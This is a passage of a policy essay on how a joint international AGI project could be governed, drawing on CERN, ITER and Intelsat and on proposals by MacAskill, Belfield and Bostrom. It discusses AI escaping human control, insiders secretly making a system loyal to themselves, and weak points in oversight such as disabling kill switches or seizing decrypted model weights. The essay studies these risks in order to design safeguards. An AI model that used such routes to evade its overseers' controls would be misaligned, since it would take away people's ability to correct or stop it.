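Delay is the most visible failure in this group. The Large Hadron Collider started about three years late. If the current schedule holds, ITER will begin research about eighteen years after its first plasma was originally due. Joint control is only part of the reason, since large national projects also run late. The United States canceled its own accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993, after the estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion. Intelsat shows that a joint project can be quick when one member already has most of the technology and lets its own company manage the work.

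That speed disadvantaged the other members, and Intelsat is the one clear case of dominance. Underfunding is harder to classify. ITER suffered from late and missing contributions, and CERN went through one painful budget squeeze. EFAI begins with little money compared with the companies in its field, but it is too early to tell whether it will fail.

In all of these projects, the members could still correct the staff. CERN's council and ITER's members replaced leaders, and Intelsat's members took the management away from COMSAT. This is some evidence against expecting runaway autonomy in a technical project, but in each case the members had strong leverage because they supplied the money, the parts or the rockets, and the staff had no leverage over them.

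The cases are also too few, and too famous, to show how often such projects go wrong. EFAI has no record yet, which leaves three. Even if one project in four lost control of its staff, there would be about a 42 percent chance that none of the three did. People remember CERN because it succeeded and ITER because it is so late. ELDO, which failed at its only task, rarely appears on lists of models for AI, and proposals that never found enough members don't appear at all. A fair estimate would require listing every joint technical project from its founding, including military ones such as shared fighter aircraft, before looking at the results. A designer can reasonably expect delay and quarrels over contributions, but these cases don't support a percentage for either.

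## Whether a joint AI project would break the pattern

The staff of CERN, ITER and Intelsat had no leverage over the governments that paid them. The staff of an AI project might gain it if they built a system far more capable than any other, in which case the record of earlier organizations could be a poor guide. But the project would need chips, electricity and land, and some government would control each of these. Detailed plans for a joint project are mostly concerned with which government would have that control, and much less with the staff.

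### A laboratory that becomes a government

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar describe the most extreme possibility in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). MacAskill uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, more cheaply. Its builders must decide whose wishes it will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. The board would then control the AGI and any later systems that the AGI helps to build. If those systems soon became far more capable than any human, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The project would then govern the world in practice, even if nobody had planned that.

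MacAskill and Hadshar call these details speculative and present the outcome as one of several possibilities. The outcome depends on three assumptions. The first is that alignment works, meaning engineers can get the system to do what the board wants. If they can't, the board has no such power, and its members face the same uncontrolled AI system as everyone else.

Progress also has to be fast. MacAskill and Hadshar think an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and improves itself at a growing rate, is fairly likely. They don't know how fast it would be, how long it would last, or how far the project could get without outside suppliers. In a footnote to a related proposal, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant about joint projects, partly because an explosion driven by better software alone now seems to him more likely to be muted.

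Finally, the project has to keep its lead long enough to use it. The history of the atomic bomb gives some reason to doubt that it would. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Toby Ord argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas about AI would leak even under wartime secrecy, so rival teams would stay close behind.

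How long the lead lasts also depends on who has it. A government can monitor a company on its territory and take it over. Other countries can threaten a single government with war, or refuse to sell it parts for making chips, until it shares its models. MacAskill and Hadshar expect a group of governments to be harder to stop, because it would have more military power, might include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer countries outside to object. They still prefer a group, since its members can oppose one another if one turns authoritarian. A joint project could therefore be safer for its members than a single government's project, while putting everyone else in more danger.

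This is not runaway autonomy in the strict sense. If the board has the last word and alignment works, the members have more control over their organization than the members of any earlier one. But the rest of the world can no longer control them, or whichever of them dominates the board. The staff could escape the members' control only if someone inside trained the system to be loyal to someone else or stopped obeying the board. MacAskill and Hadshar raise this danger for private companies, whose chief executive might outwit the board, or ignore it once AGI exists. The executive head of an international project could try the same thing.

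If alignment failed, the project's AI could also depart from the members' wishes in large, lasting ways that they couldn't correct, without any official intending it. The history of aid agencies and development banks offers no evidence of how likely that is.

### What very capable AI would do to the members' controls

Members' contributions would give them less leverage if the project earned its own money. Suppose the laboratory costs 100 a year, the members cover whatever it doesn't earn, and one member pays a fifth of their total. If the laboratory earns nothing, that member can withhold 20. If sales of AI services bring in 90, the members owe only 10, and that member can withhold only 2. Once sales exceed 100, the members owe nothing and have no payments to withhold.

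That point may be a long way off. OpenAI's operating losses still exceed its revenue, and MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A project that needs sums like these from governments every year or two is unusually dependent on them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield suggests using this dependence as a control, by starting with a pilot project and having the members decide separately on each larger generation of computers. But they might pay too little, as members of other organizations often have.

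Hiring, the control that mattered most in Heldt and colleagues' comparison of UN institutions, would change even more. An AI system has no nationality and no contract to renew, so governments could not steer it by placing their own citizens in key posts. They would have to rely on the model specification, a document that sets out how the system should behave. This control is stronger in one way, because the same rules would apply to every copy of the system at once. It is also more fragile, since a few engineers could alter every copy's behavior by secretly changing the training.

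Human officials also protect an organization from its members. They can refuse an improper order, leak it, or quietly build support elsewhere, as the World Food Programme's staff did during the Cold War. An AI workforce would do none of this unless trained to. Replacing staff with AI could therefore make interference by members more likely, even as it reduced the risk of disloyal officials.

Monitoring is hard when only insiders understand the system. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how the US government might run such a project on its own and points out that the technical teams would learn of danger before their leaders did. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that these teams report at fixed intervals, whenever the project scales up its computing by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. Engineers who disagree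 with their managers could have a representative argue their case anonymously. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block new models.

Urgent warnings would need a faster route. The report's precedent is a US government system for intelligence alerts, which in its first year cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An international project would have to warn several governments at once, and secrets could leak from any of them.

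The members could also use AI to check the project's work. That would help a great deal if they had capable systems of their own. But several proposals would ban frontier training outside the project, and then the best AI available for checking the project would be one the project had built.

Members of a joint AI project could keep all their formal powers and still vote too late to affect the outcome. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) expects ordinary rule-making to fall behind if AI improves quickly, leaving a lot to the judgment and values of the people in key positions. Suppose a board needs three months to investigate a problem and assemble a majority, and AI has made the laboratory's research ten times faster. By the time the board votes, the staff have done work that would once have taken about two and a half years, and the decision may no longer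 matter.

The strength of a member's threat to leave depends on how well it could manage outside. The best measure of this is probably what Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, a dissatisfied government loses little by leaving, but if it is large, the country could lose its best cyber defenses and much of its economic growth.

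Governments outside the United States have already experienced this. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, then its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to a more limited public version. It later lifted the restriction, and nobody abroad had a vote on either decision.

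A joint AI project would also make the threat of leaving more unequal. The United States could leave and carry on with its own companies. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power on its own can match American or Chinese AI, but middle powers can keep some freedom of choice by acting together. If they could credibly threaten to leave as a group, they would have much more influence than if they threatened to leave one by one.

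### What stays on the members' territory

An AI laboratory depends on physical infrastructure. Belfield (2024) estimated that the largest training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as the biggest nuclear power plants produce. The staff could not hide a site like that or move it abroad, and they would have no army or police to stop a government from cutting off the power and closing the site.

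The supply of new chips is easy to interrupt as well. Many steps in making them involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Several of the chip companies are in countries that would probably be members, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

These controls work at different speeds. Cutting the electricity stops a computer at once, but refusing to sell new chips doesn't affect those already installed. Neither retrieves a stolen copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Belfield also warns that the approach would be less convincing if better algorithms made huge computing centers unnecessary.

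More importantly, the members don't hold any of these controls as a group. The Netherlands can stop exports of chip-making machines, and the United States can send soldiers to a data center in Texas, without the board's permission. Physical control therefore protects very well against rebellious staff, but it does little to protect the other members from the country that hosts the computers. Belfield would put the main computing centers in the United States and have American security agencies guard them.

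Governments that understood the stakes might also set up tighter controls from the start. MacAskill's proposal *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) considers one situation in which American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and another in which they take an intelligence explosion seriously. MacAskill thinks something close to the first is more likely, but that a joint project is more likely to come about in the second. If he is right, the members of any joint project that comes about will probably be unusually alert to its dangers, and Guzman's cautious founders are a better model for them than careless ones.

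Governments could still pay attention too late. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, which proposes a shared AI program under multilateral oversight, suggests that people will probably recognize only in hindsight when AI became powerful enough to let one state dominate the others. Governments that founded a project mainly to share costs might not realize how powerful it had become until their best chance to restrain it had passed.

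The most cautious response is not to join. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it because, according to one study that Hatz reviews, it believed the plan would cement American dominance. The study concludes that rivals will not think an AI plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. It also argues that the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

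### MacAskill's test case

MacAskill's proposal, the most specific one available, is modeled on Intelsat. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join later. Companies could also buy shares, but without voting rights. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work, and its members would agree to stop training frontier models elsewhere.

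The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. They include which company does the work, what rules the AI follows, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. The main provisions guard against quite different failures:

| Provision | What it mainly guards against |
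|---|---|
| American majority for ordinary decisions | Deadlock, or an American refusal to join |
| Higher bar for major decisions | Domination by the United States |
| Kill switches in the data centers, open to every founder | An American takeover of the project |
| Encrypted model weights, with a part held by each founder | An American takeover, and theft by outsiders |
| Rules against an AI loyal to one country or person | Domination, and disloyal insiders |
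| Training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than otherwise | Falling behind competitors |
| Profits and AI access for cooperative non-members | Theft, sabotage or racing by outsiders |
| A temporary treaty | Locking in a bad arrangement |

Several of these provisions target the most powerful member, and few deal with staff. The members could change contractors by a major decision, and the organization would own the resulting models. But MacAskill says little about how the members would supervise the contractor's managers or find out that something had gone wrong.

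The higher bar may also be less secure than it looks, because it depends on whose shares count. The eight founders other than the United States would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, which are those that have agreed not to train frontier models themselves, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. If the 10 percent carries no votes, the founders would cast all the votes with 67 percent of the shares until someone buys the shares for sale.

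If a major decision needs two-thirds of all shares, the founders together barely have enough, so a single founder with an average holding of about 1.9 percent could block it. But if it needs two-thirds of the shares that carry votes, the United States has 52 out of 67, or 78 percent, and meets the threshold alone. The separate consent rule would still require five other founders to agree. MacAskill includes that rule in the main proposal, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits it and mentions only the two-thirds vote. Negotiators would presumably fix this, but the omission shows how much the protection of smaller members can depend on one sentence.

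Even the full version does not let the others act against the United States by voting. They would have at most 48 percent of the vote, and enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, so an American government that broke the agreement could block any penalty. The physical safeguards matter so much because they are the only ones that could work without American votes.

MacAskill proposes the kill switches in case the United States takes full control of the data centers after building AGI. If any founding country could use them alone, New Zealand could halt the whole project, perhaps during an unrelated dispute. Bostrom describes a way to share this power. Each country uses a cryptographic key to send regular signals, and the data centers run only while enough signals arrive. If any six of nine countries could stop the data centers by withholding their signals, the centers would need at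 least four signals to keep running.

MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that the United States might not accept the switches, and suggests letting each founder own some of the chips and destroy only those. That would leave the American chips running. Half of the project's data centers would also be in the United States, where a government planning a takeover could try to disable the switches first. The other founders would have to notice in time, so the problem of monitoring would remain.

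The weights would be unusable unless two-thirds of the founders agreed to decrypt them. This protects a stored model well, but using the model means running it, and unless engineers find a practical way to run it encrypted, a decrypted copy will exist in some data center. A country that seized the building at the right moment might not need the other founders' parts of the key. MacAskill adds the condition "if technically feasible" to this safeguard.

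The treaty would be temporary, with a permanent agreement due within five years after AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members did replace their interim rules, but even with satellites, the United States still needed to cooperate with its allies. Five years after AGI is very late to start bargaining with whoever controls it if the assumptions behind the world-government argument are right, though the deadline seems reasonable if progress is slower.

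MacAskill's own main worries include weakness. An international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one, so it might fall behind competitors, and incompetence could even lead to AI escaping human control. More participants would also make secrets harder to protect. Fear of bureaucracy helps explain the American majority. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents other countries' limited role as a way to keep the project from getting bogged down, with the United States making the day-to-day decisions.

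MacAskill therefore accepts a greater danger of domination to reduce the danger of weakness. That may well be the right trade, but incompetence complicates the usual choice between weak organizations and uncontrollable ones, because a weak laboratory could lose control of its AI even if its staff were loyal. With too few good engineers, slow decisions and a competitor close behind, it might skip safety tests or fail to understand the results.

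### Other designs

Belfield's joint project would give the allies even less formal power. The United States would make the decisions after informing and consulting the other governments and the companies involved. The allies' influence would come from these consultations and from their ability to withdraw. Belfield thinks that requiring consensus or a majority of countries would risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted, and that either risk could keep it from joining.

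Belfield compares this project with a purely American one and a private one. He ranks the allied version first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostility and preventing misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgments, and the favorable ones depend on the allies having real influence. The allies supply essential chips and machines, but they rely on the United States for defense, and Belfield doubts that those in East Asia could do without it. *Should there be just one western AGI project* is more negative about merging Western efforts. It concludes that a merger would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power, but is very uncertain about this.

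Bostrom would avoid a new international organization by having companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares widely, including to foreign governments and citizens. He doubts that an AI version of CERN could move as fast as a company or keep its secrets with an international staff. Established property law might also be more reliable than a new treaty, and influential shareholders in many countries would have a personal reason to defend it.

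The host government could still seize the company, which Bostrom considers a serious danger. Very profitable AI companies would be tempting political targets, especially if voters blamed them for lost jobs. One of Bostrom's remedies is to spread data centers across several countries, so that other governments could seize those on their territory if the host broke its promises. Private ownership changes who the members are, but the design still has to restrain a dominant state.

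Current AI diplomacy is mostly about supervising AI, not building it together. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, check compliance and bring governments together when AI passed agreed thresholds. *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (Euronews, 2026) reports that two months later António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks.

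Such a body would have no powerful models of its own, so its staff would be in a much weaker position than the staff of a joint laboratory. The United States and China, where the leading developers are, did not sign the September statement. Without them, the inspectors might have nothing important to inspect. Belfield suggests allowing only countries whose regulation passes an international agency's checks to import the most advanced chips. That would give the agency leverage that the four-person unit for biological weapons has never had, if the few countries that make the chips were willing to withhold them.

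## How to weigh a common failure against a rare and severe one

Weak international organizations are much easier to find than clear cases of runaway autonomy. The founders of a joint AI project may still need to worry at least as much about runaway autonomy, because a rare failure can matter more than a common one if it is severe enough. People insure their houses against fire, for example, even though a dripping tap is much more likely.

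### Probability times loss

A common way to compare risks like these is by *expected harm*, the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss it would cause. The numbers below are invented, and the units of loss are arbitrary:

| Failure | Probability | Loss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| Interference | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Runaway autonomy | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |

Weakness is twenty times as likely as runaway autonomy in this example, but its expected harm is only a fifth as large.

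Runaway autonomy has the greater expected harm when its probability times its loss exceeds the same product for weakness. Since the probability is 40% for weakness and 2% for runaway autonomy, the loss from runaway autonomy has to be more than 20 times the loss from weakness. If the loss from weakness is 10, the loss from runaway autonomy has to exceed 200. To outweigh interference as well, it has to exceed 500. At a loss of 300, for example, runaway autonomy would have an expected harm of 6, compared with 4 for weakness and 10 for interference.

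People who agree about how often staff escape control can therefore still disagree about what to guard against. Someone who thinks the staff of an AI project could do about as much damage as those of a badly run aid agency will put the ratio of losses near 1, while someone who takes seriously the possibility that a laboratory could become a world government will put it in the thousands.

Founders also can't decide from expected harm alone how much effort to put into preventing each danger, because that depends on what a precaution would change. Suppose tighter control lowers the probability of runaway autonomy from 2 to 1 percent, which reduces expected harm by 10, and raises the probability of weakness from 40 to 60 percent, which increases it by 2. The control is then worthwhile. But if it lowers the probability of runaway autonomy only to 1.8 percent, it reduces expected harm by 2 and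 increases it by 2, so there is no net benefit. Nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of such a rare event.

### What a clean record can prove

The obvious way to estimate the 2 percent in the example is to look at past organizations. Nobody has checked all 561 organizations in the count of defunct and surviving bodies for runaway autonomy, but suppose someone did and found that none had ever escaped its members' control.

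If each organization escapes with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* organizations does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent, or 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Higher rates would make a clean record too surprising. The limit depends heavily on how many cases there are:

| Reference class, if none escaped | *n* | Upper limit |
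|---|---|---|
| CERN, ITER and Intelsat | 3 | 63% |
| Ten comparable technical projects | 10 | 26% |
| The institutions in Lall's study | 54 | 5.4% |
| All organizations in the count | 561 | 0.5% |

(There is a shortcut for large samples, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster. The limit is about 3 divided by *n*, provided *n* is over 30.)

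Expected harm should be calculated from a best estimate of the rate rather than an upper limit. That estimate is the average of the rates that remain plausible, weighted by how plausible each one is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that a decision should draw on everything known about the rate, including what people had reason to believe before they saw the record.

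Suppose founders start by treating every rate of runaway autonomy from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After *n* cases without it, their average estimate of the rate is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 8.3 percent for ten cases and 0.18 percent for 561. If the loss is 1,000, the expected harm of runaway autonomy is 83 in the small reference class and 1.8 in the large one. The expected harm of weakness is 4, so which failure looks worse depends on the choice of reference class, even though the losses are the same.

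That starting point is also unreasonable because it assumes a 50 percent chance that most organizations run away. Winkler and colleagues show that such supposedly neutral assumptions strongly affect the estimate when no failures have been observed. With ten cases and no failures, different neutral assumptions put the upper limit on the failure rate anywhere from almost zero to 23.8 percent.

A more sensible founder might start at 2 percent, held about as firmly as if the founder had seen one organization in fifty run away. Seeing ten more organizations that did not run away would lower this estimate to one in 60, or 1.7 percent, while seeing 561 more would lower it to one in 611, or 0.16 percent. After a short clean record, the estimate therefore still depends mostly on what the founder believed beforehand.

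Using the upper limit to be cautious can understate a danger, as it did in a case Winkler and colleagues describe. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The upper limit for the rate of false alarms gave a 1.8 percent chance that she had the disorder, while their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3 percent. Founders who exaggerate the risk of runaway staff can make a similar mistake, because they will accept controls that make weakness more likely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several upper limits.

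The formula for the limit also requires independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook. International organizations meet none of these conditions very well.

The 561 organizations are not independent, because the same governments founded many of them and officials from older bodies helped design the newer ones. If they provided only as much information as 50 independent organizations, the upper limit on the rate of runaway cases would rise from 0.5 to 5.8 percent. Slack also comes in degrees, and some of it stays hidden. If observers noticed only half of runaway cases, the limit would double.

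The probability of failure is also unlikely to be the same for every organization. According to *The Death of Major International Organizations*, governments dissolve major organizations at considerably lower rates than minor ones, although 21 major ones have died since 1815. A forecast for a major body based on the average for all organizations would therefore overestimate its chance of being dissolved. The rate of runaway autonomy could vary just as much, perhaps in the other direction, since a major body has more power to misuse. No reference class contains an organization whose staff held AI far more capable than anyone else's, so the historical record sets no upper limit on the probability of runaway autonomy in such an organization.

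### Whether weakness is mild

The loss of 10 assigned to weakness in the example may be far too low for an AI project. An aid agency that runs out of money helps fewer people, but a weak AI laboratory could lose control of its system, as MacAskill fears, or fail to protect its model weights from theft.

International organizations already attract skilled attackers. The UN computing center's *2023 Cyber Threat Landscape Report* (UNICC, 2024) found that threats to UN bodies were becoming more frequent and severe, and came from advanced groups as well as criminals and activists. The Joint Inspection Unit's *Cybersecurity in the United Nations system organizations* (2021) found that these bodies' defenses differed significantly in maturity. At a later event, UN inspectors urged governments to give the organizations the resources they need to protect their data. This evidence doesn't measure how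 well a well-funded AI laboratory would resist a hostile state, but a poorly funded one would presumably do worse.

Even a small chance that weakness ends in disaster changes the ranking. Suppose 5 percent of weak projects end in a loss of 1,000 and the rest in a loss of 10. The average loss from weakness is then 59.5 instead of 10, and its expected harm is 23.8, more than the 20 for runaway autonomy. The expected harms are equal when about 4 percent of weak projects end in disaster. Nobody knows whether the true figure is above or below that, which makes the argument that runaway autonomy is rarer but much worse less secure.

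### One Western project or several

The most direct attempt to weigh such risks for AI is *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a rough research note published in December 2024. Davidson and Hadshar ask whether the West should merge its AGI efforts into a single project, which they expect would work closely with the US government. They compare the effects on racing, theft and the concentration of power.

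A single project would have no Western competitor, so it would have less reason to neglect safety. But regulation could also slow a race between companies, and competition gives companies a reason to scrutinize one another's systems and publish safety research. The effect on China is unclear. If the United States pooled its chips and pulled further ahead, it could slow down at the most dangerous stage without losing its lead. But China might respond by pooling its own chips.

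The risk of theft is just as hard to judge. One project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also be a more tempting target, and if it were big enough, it might have more employees and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger is more likely to keep out less capable thieves than to stop China, which would have the resources and a stronger motive.

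They worry most about concentrated power. If a single project had no rivals, fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose misconduct or discover that someone had secretly made the AI loyal to themselves. The project would also have no commercial need to share its best systems. If AI made growth explosive enough, a coup in the United States could lead to a permanent dictatorship, or even control of the world. They had not seen a plan with checks and balances that looked nearly strong enough to constrain such a powerful project.

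They therefore lean against a merger, very tentatively, and have not modeled the trade-off between the risks. They also think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects. They put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. Someone with a higher estimate who also thought a merger would slow the race could reach the opposite conclusion from the same arguments.

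This argument weighs the likelihood of each failure against its severity without estimating either, and it depends on judgments that can't be checked against the record of past organizations. The danger they emphasize is also closer to government interference than to runaway staff, because the sponsoring government could be among those who misuse the project.

### Safeguards that trade one failure for another

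If the probabilities and losses are this uncertain, founders have good reason to look for safeguards that don't depend on getting them right. Some common safeguards reduce one failure by making another more likely, while others may reduce several at once:

| Safeguard | Weakness | Interference | Runaway autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budgets | More likely | More likely if one member pays a large share | Less likely |
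| A veto for every member | More likely | Mixed | Mixed |
| Assured funding within a narrow mandate | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely if members enforce the mandate |
| Expiry dates | Less likely if renewal is easy | More likely if one member can block renewal | Less likely |
| Divided custody of the model | Less likely, by making theft harder | Less likely | Less likely |

An annual budget lets members quickly stop paying a staff they no longer trust, but it also lets one large member leave the staff badly short of money even when every other member trusts them.

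The evidence on the effects of this kind of control is indirect, because it comes from earmarked money. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, studied 7,571 projects at the World Bank and four other lenders. Earmarked projects at the World Bank cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise as comparable ones, which they attribute to extra reporting and administration. Evaluators also rated the Bank's work on earmarked projects 0.06 points lower on a scale from 1 to 6. But the finding did not hold for the projects' outcomes, and among the other four lenders the drop in performance was statistically significant only at the African Development Bank. The study is therefore stronger evidence that control raises supervision costs than that it harms performance.

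Vetoes slow decisions down. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) found in *Decision-making in international organizations* that organizations perform better at making decisions when members pool their authority, as they do under majority voting. Vetoes can prevent runaway autonomy if members can use them to deny the staff new powers, but they protect staff who have already gone wrong if members can use them to block corrections.

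Founders could use this difference by requiring broad agreement before the project trains a much more capable model, but letting a simple majority stop a model already in training or in use. The project would then err toward stopping too often, so it would still be accepting some weakness in exchange for control.

### Safeguards that may reduce both

Some direct evidence supports assured funding. Heinzel, Reinsberg and Zaccaria (2025), in *Core funding and the performance of international organizations*, examined up to 3,590 projects of the UN Development Programme in 128 countries. Projects with a larger share of core money, which donors do not tie to a purpose, were smaller but met more of their objectives. Their areas also had higher levels of human development. The Programme may have put its core money into more promising projects, so the funding may not explain all of the difference.

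Money without conditions also removes one of the members' means of control, so it needs to come with a narrow mandate. Guzman argues that a narrow mandate is easier to police, and it makes members less likely to order work they haven't paid for. The UN's *Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) reports that more than 15 percent of General Assembly resolutions in 2024 demanded new activities "within existing resources", and that such resolutions were over four times as common as in 2000.

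The case for narrow mandates is weaker than the case for assured funding, since organizations with broad functions have tended to outlive specialized ones. For AI, *Should there be just one western AGI project* describes a possible division of labor in which a central project would only pre-train models, the first and most expensive stage of building them, and test them for safety. Private companies would then adapt somewhat less advanced models and sell access to them. This would give the central staff fewer ways to turn the technology into money or political influence.

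An expiry date ends a program unless enough governments agree to continue it. Without one, the program continues until enough governments agree to end it, so disagreement among members can keep its staff in place. Expiry can also free money for more useful work. The UN review found that over 85 percent of active mandates had no instructions on review or termination. In 2024 the secretariat spent more than $360 million on the direct costs of meetings and documents, over a tenth of the regular budget, and more than 60 percent of its reports covered recurring topics.

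IPS's *UN80* (2026) reports that the General Assembly voted 168 to 4 in March 2026 for a resolution on how it reviews mandates. The resolution, *Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review for an Efficient and Effective United Nations* (2026), calls for review clauses in all new and renewed mandates and suggests reviews every three to five years. It also asks for clauses that retire a mandate, but only "as appropriate", and it exempts mandates that created institutions from the planned review of old ones. It is too early to know whether the resolution will lead to any closures, but the 2025 review found that members tend to renew mandates by default even when the instructions for reviewing them are clear.

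In a joint submission published by the human rights organization ISHR (2026), campaigners made the reasonable objection that standardized expiry clauses should not decide how long human rights mandates last. A government under investigation would be happy to let the investigation lapse, so the voting rule for renewal matters a lot. If nine governments each independently support renewal with a probability of 95 percent, renewal has only a 63 percent chance under a unanimity rule but is almost certain under a majority rule.

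Under divided custody, no government, official or thief can use the model alone, as with the split encryption in MacAskill's proposal. This has no track record with frontier AI, so the case for it rests on arithmetic. Suppose nine governments each hold part of a key, and any six parts unlock the model. If a thief has a 10 percent chance of obtaining each part, the chance of getting six is about 1 in 16,000. If each government has a 10 percent chance of refusing to cooperate when the project needs the model, the chance that too many refuse is less than 1 percent. Requiring all nine parts would make theft even harder, but it would give every government a veto and raise the chance of a blockage to 61 percent.

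These figures assume that the nine governments fail independently. If one could pressure several others, or if all nine kept their parts of the key in the same software, the real protection would be much weaker.
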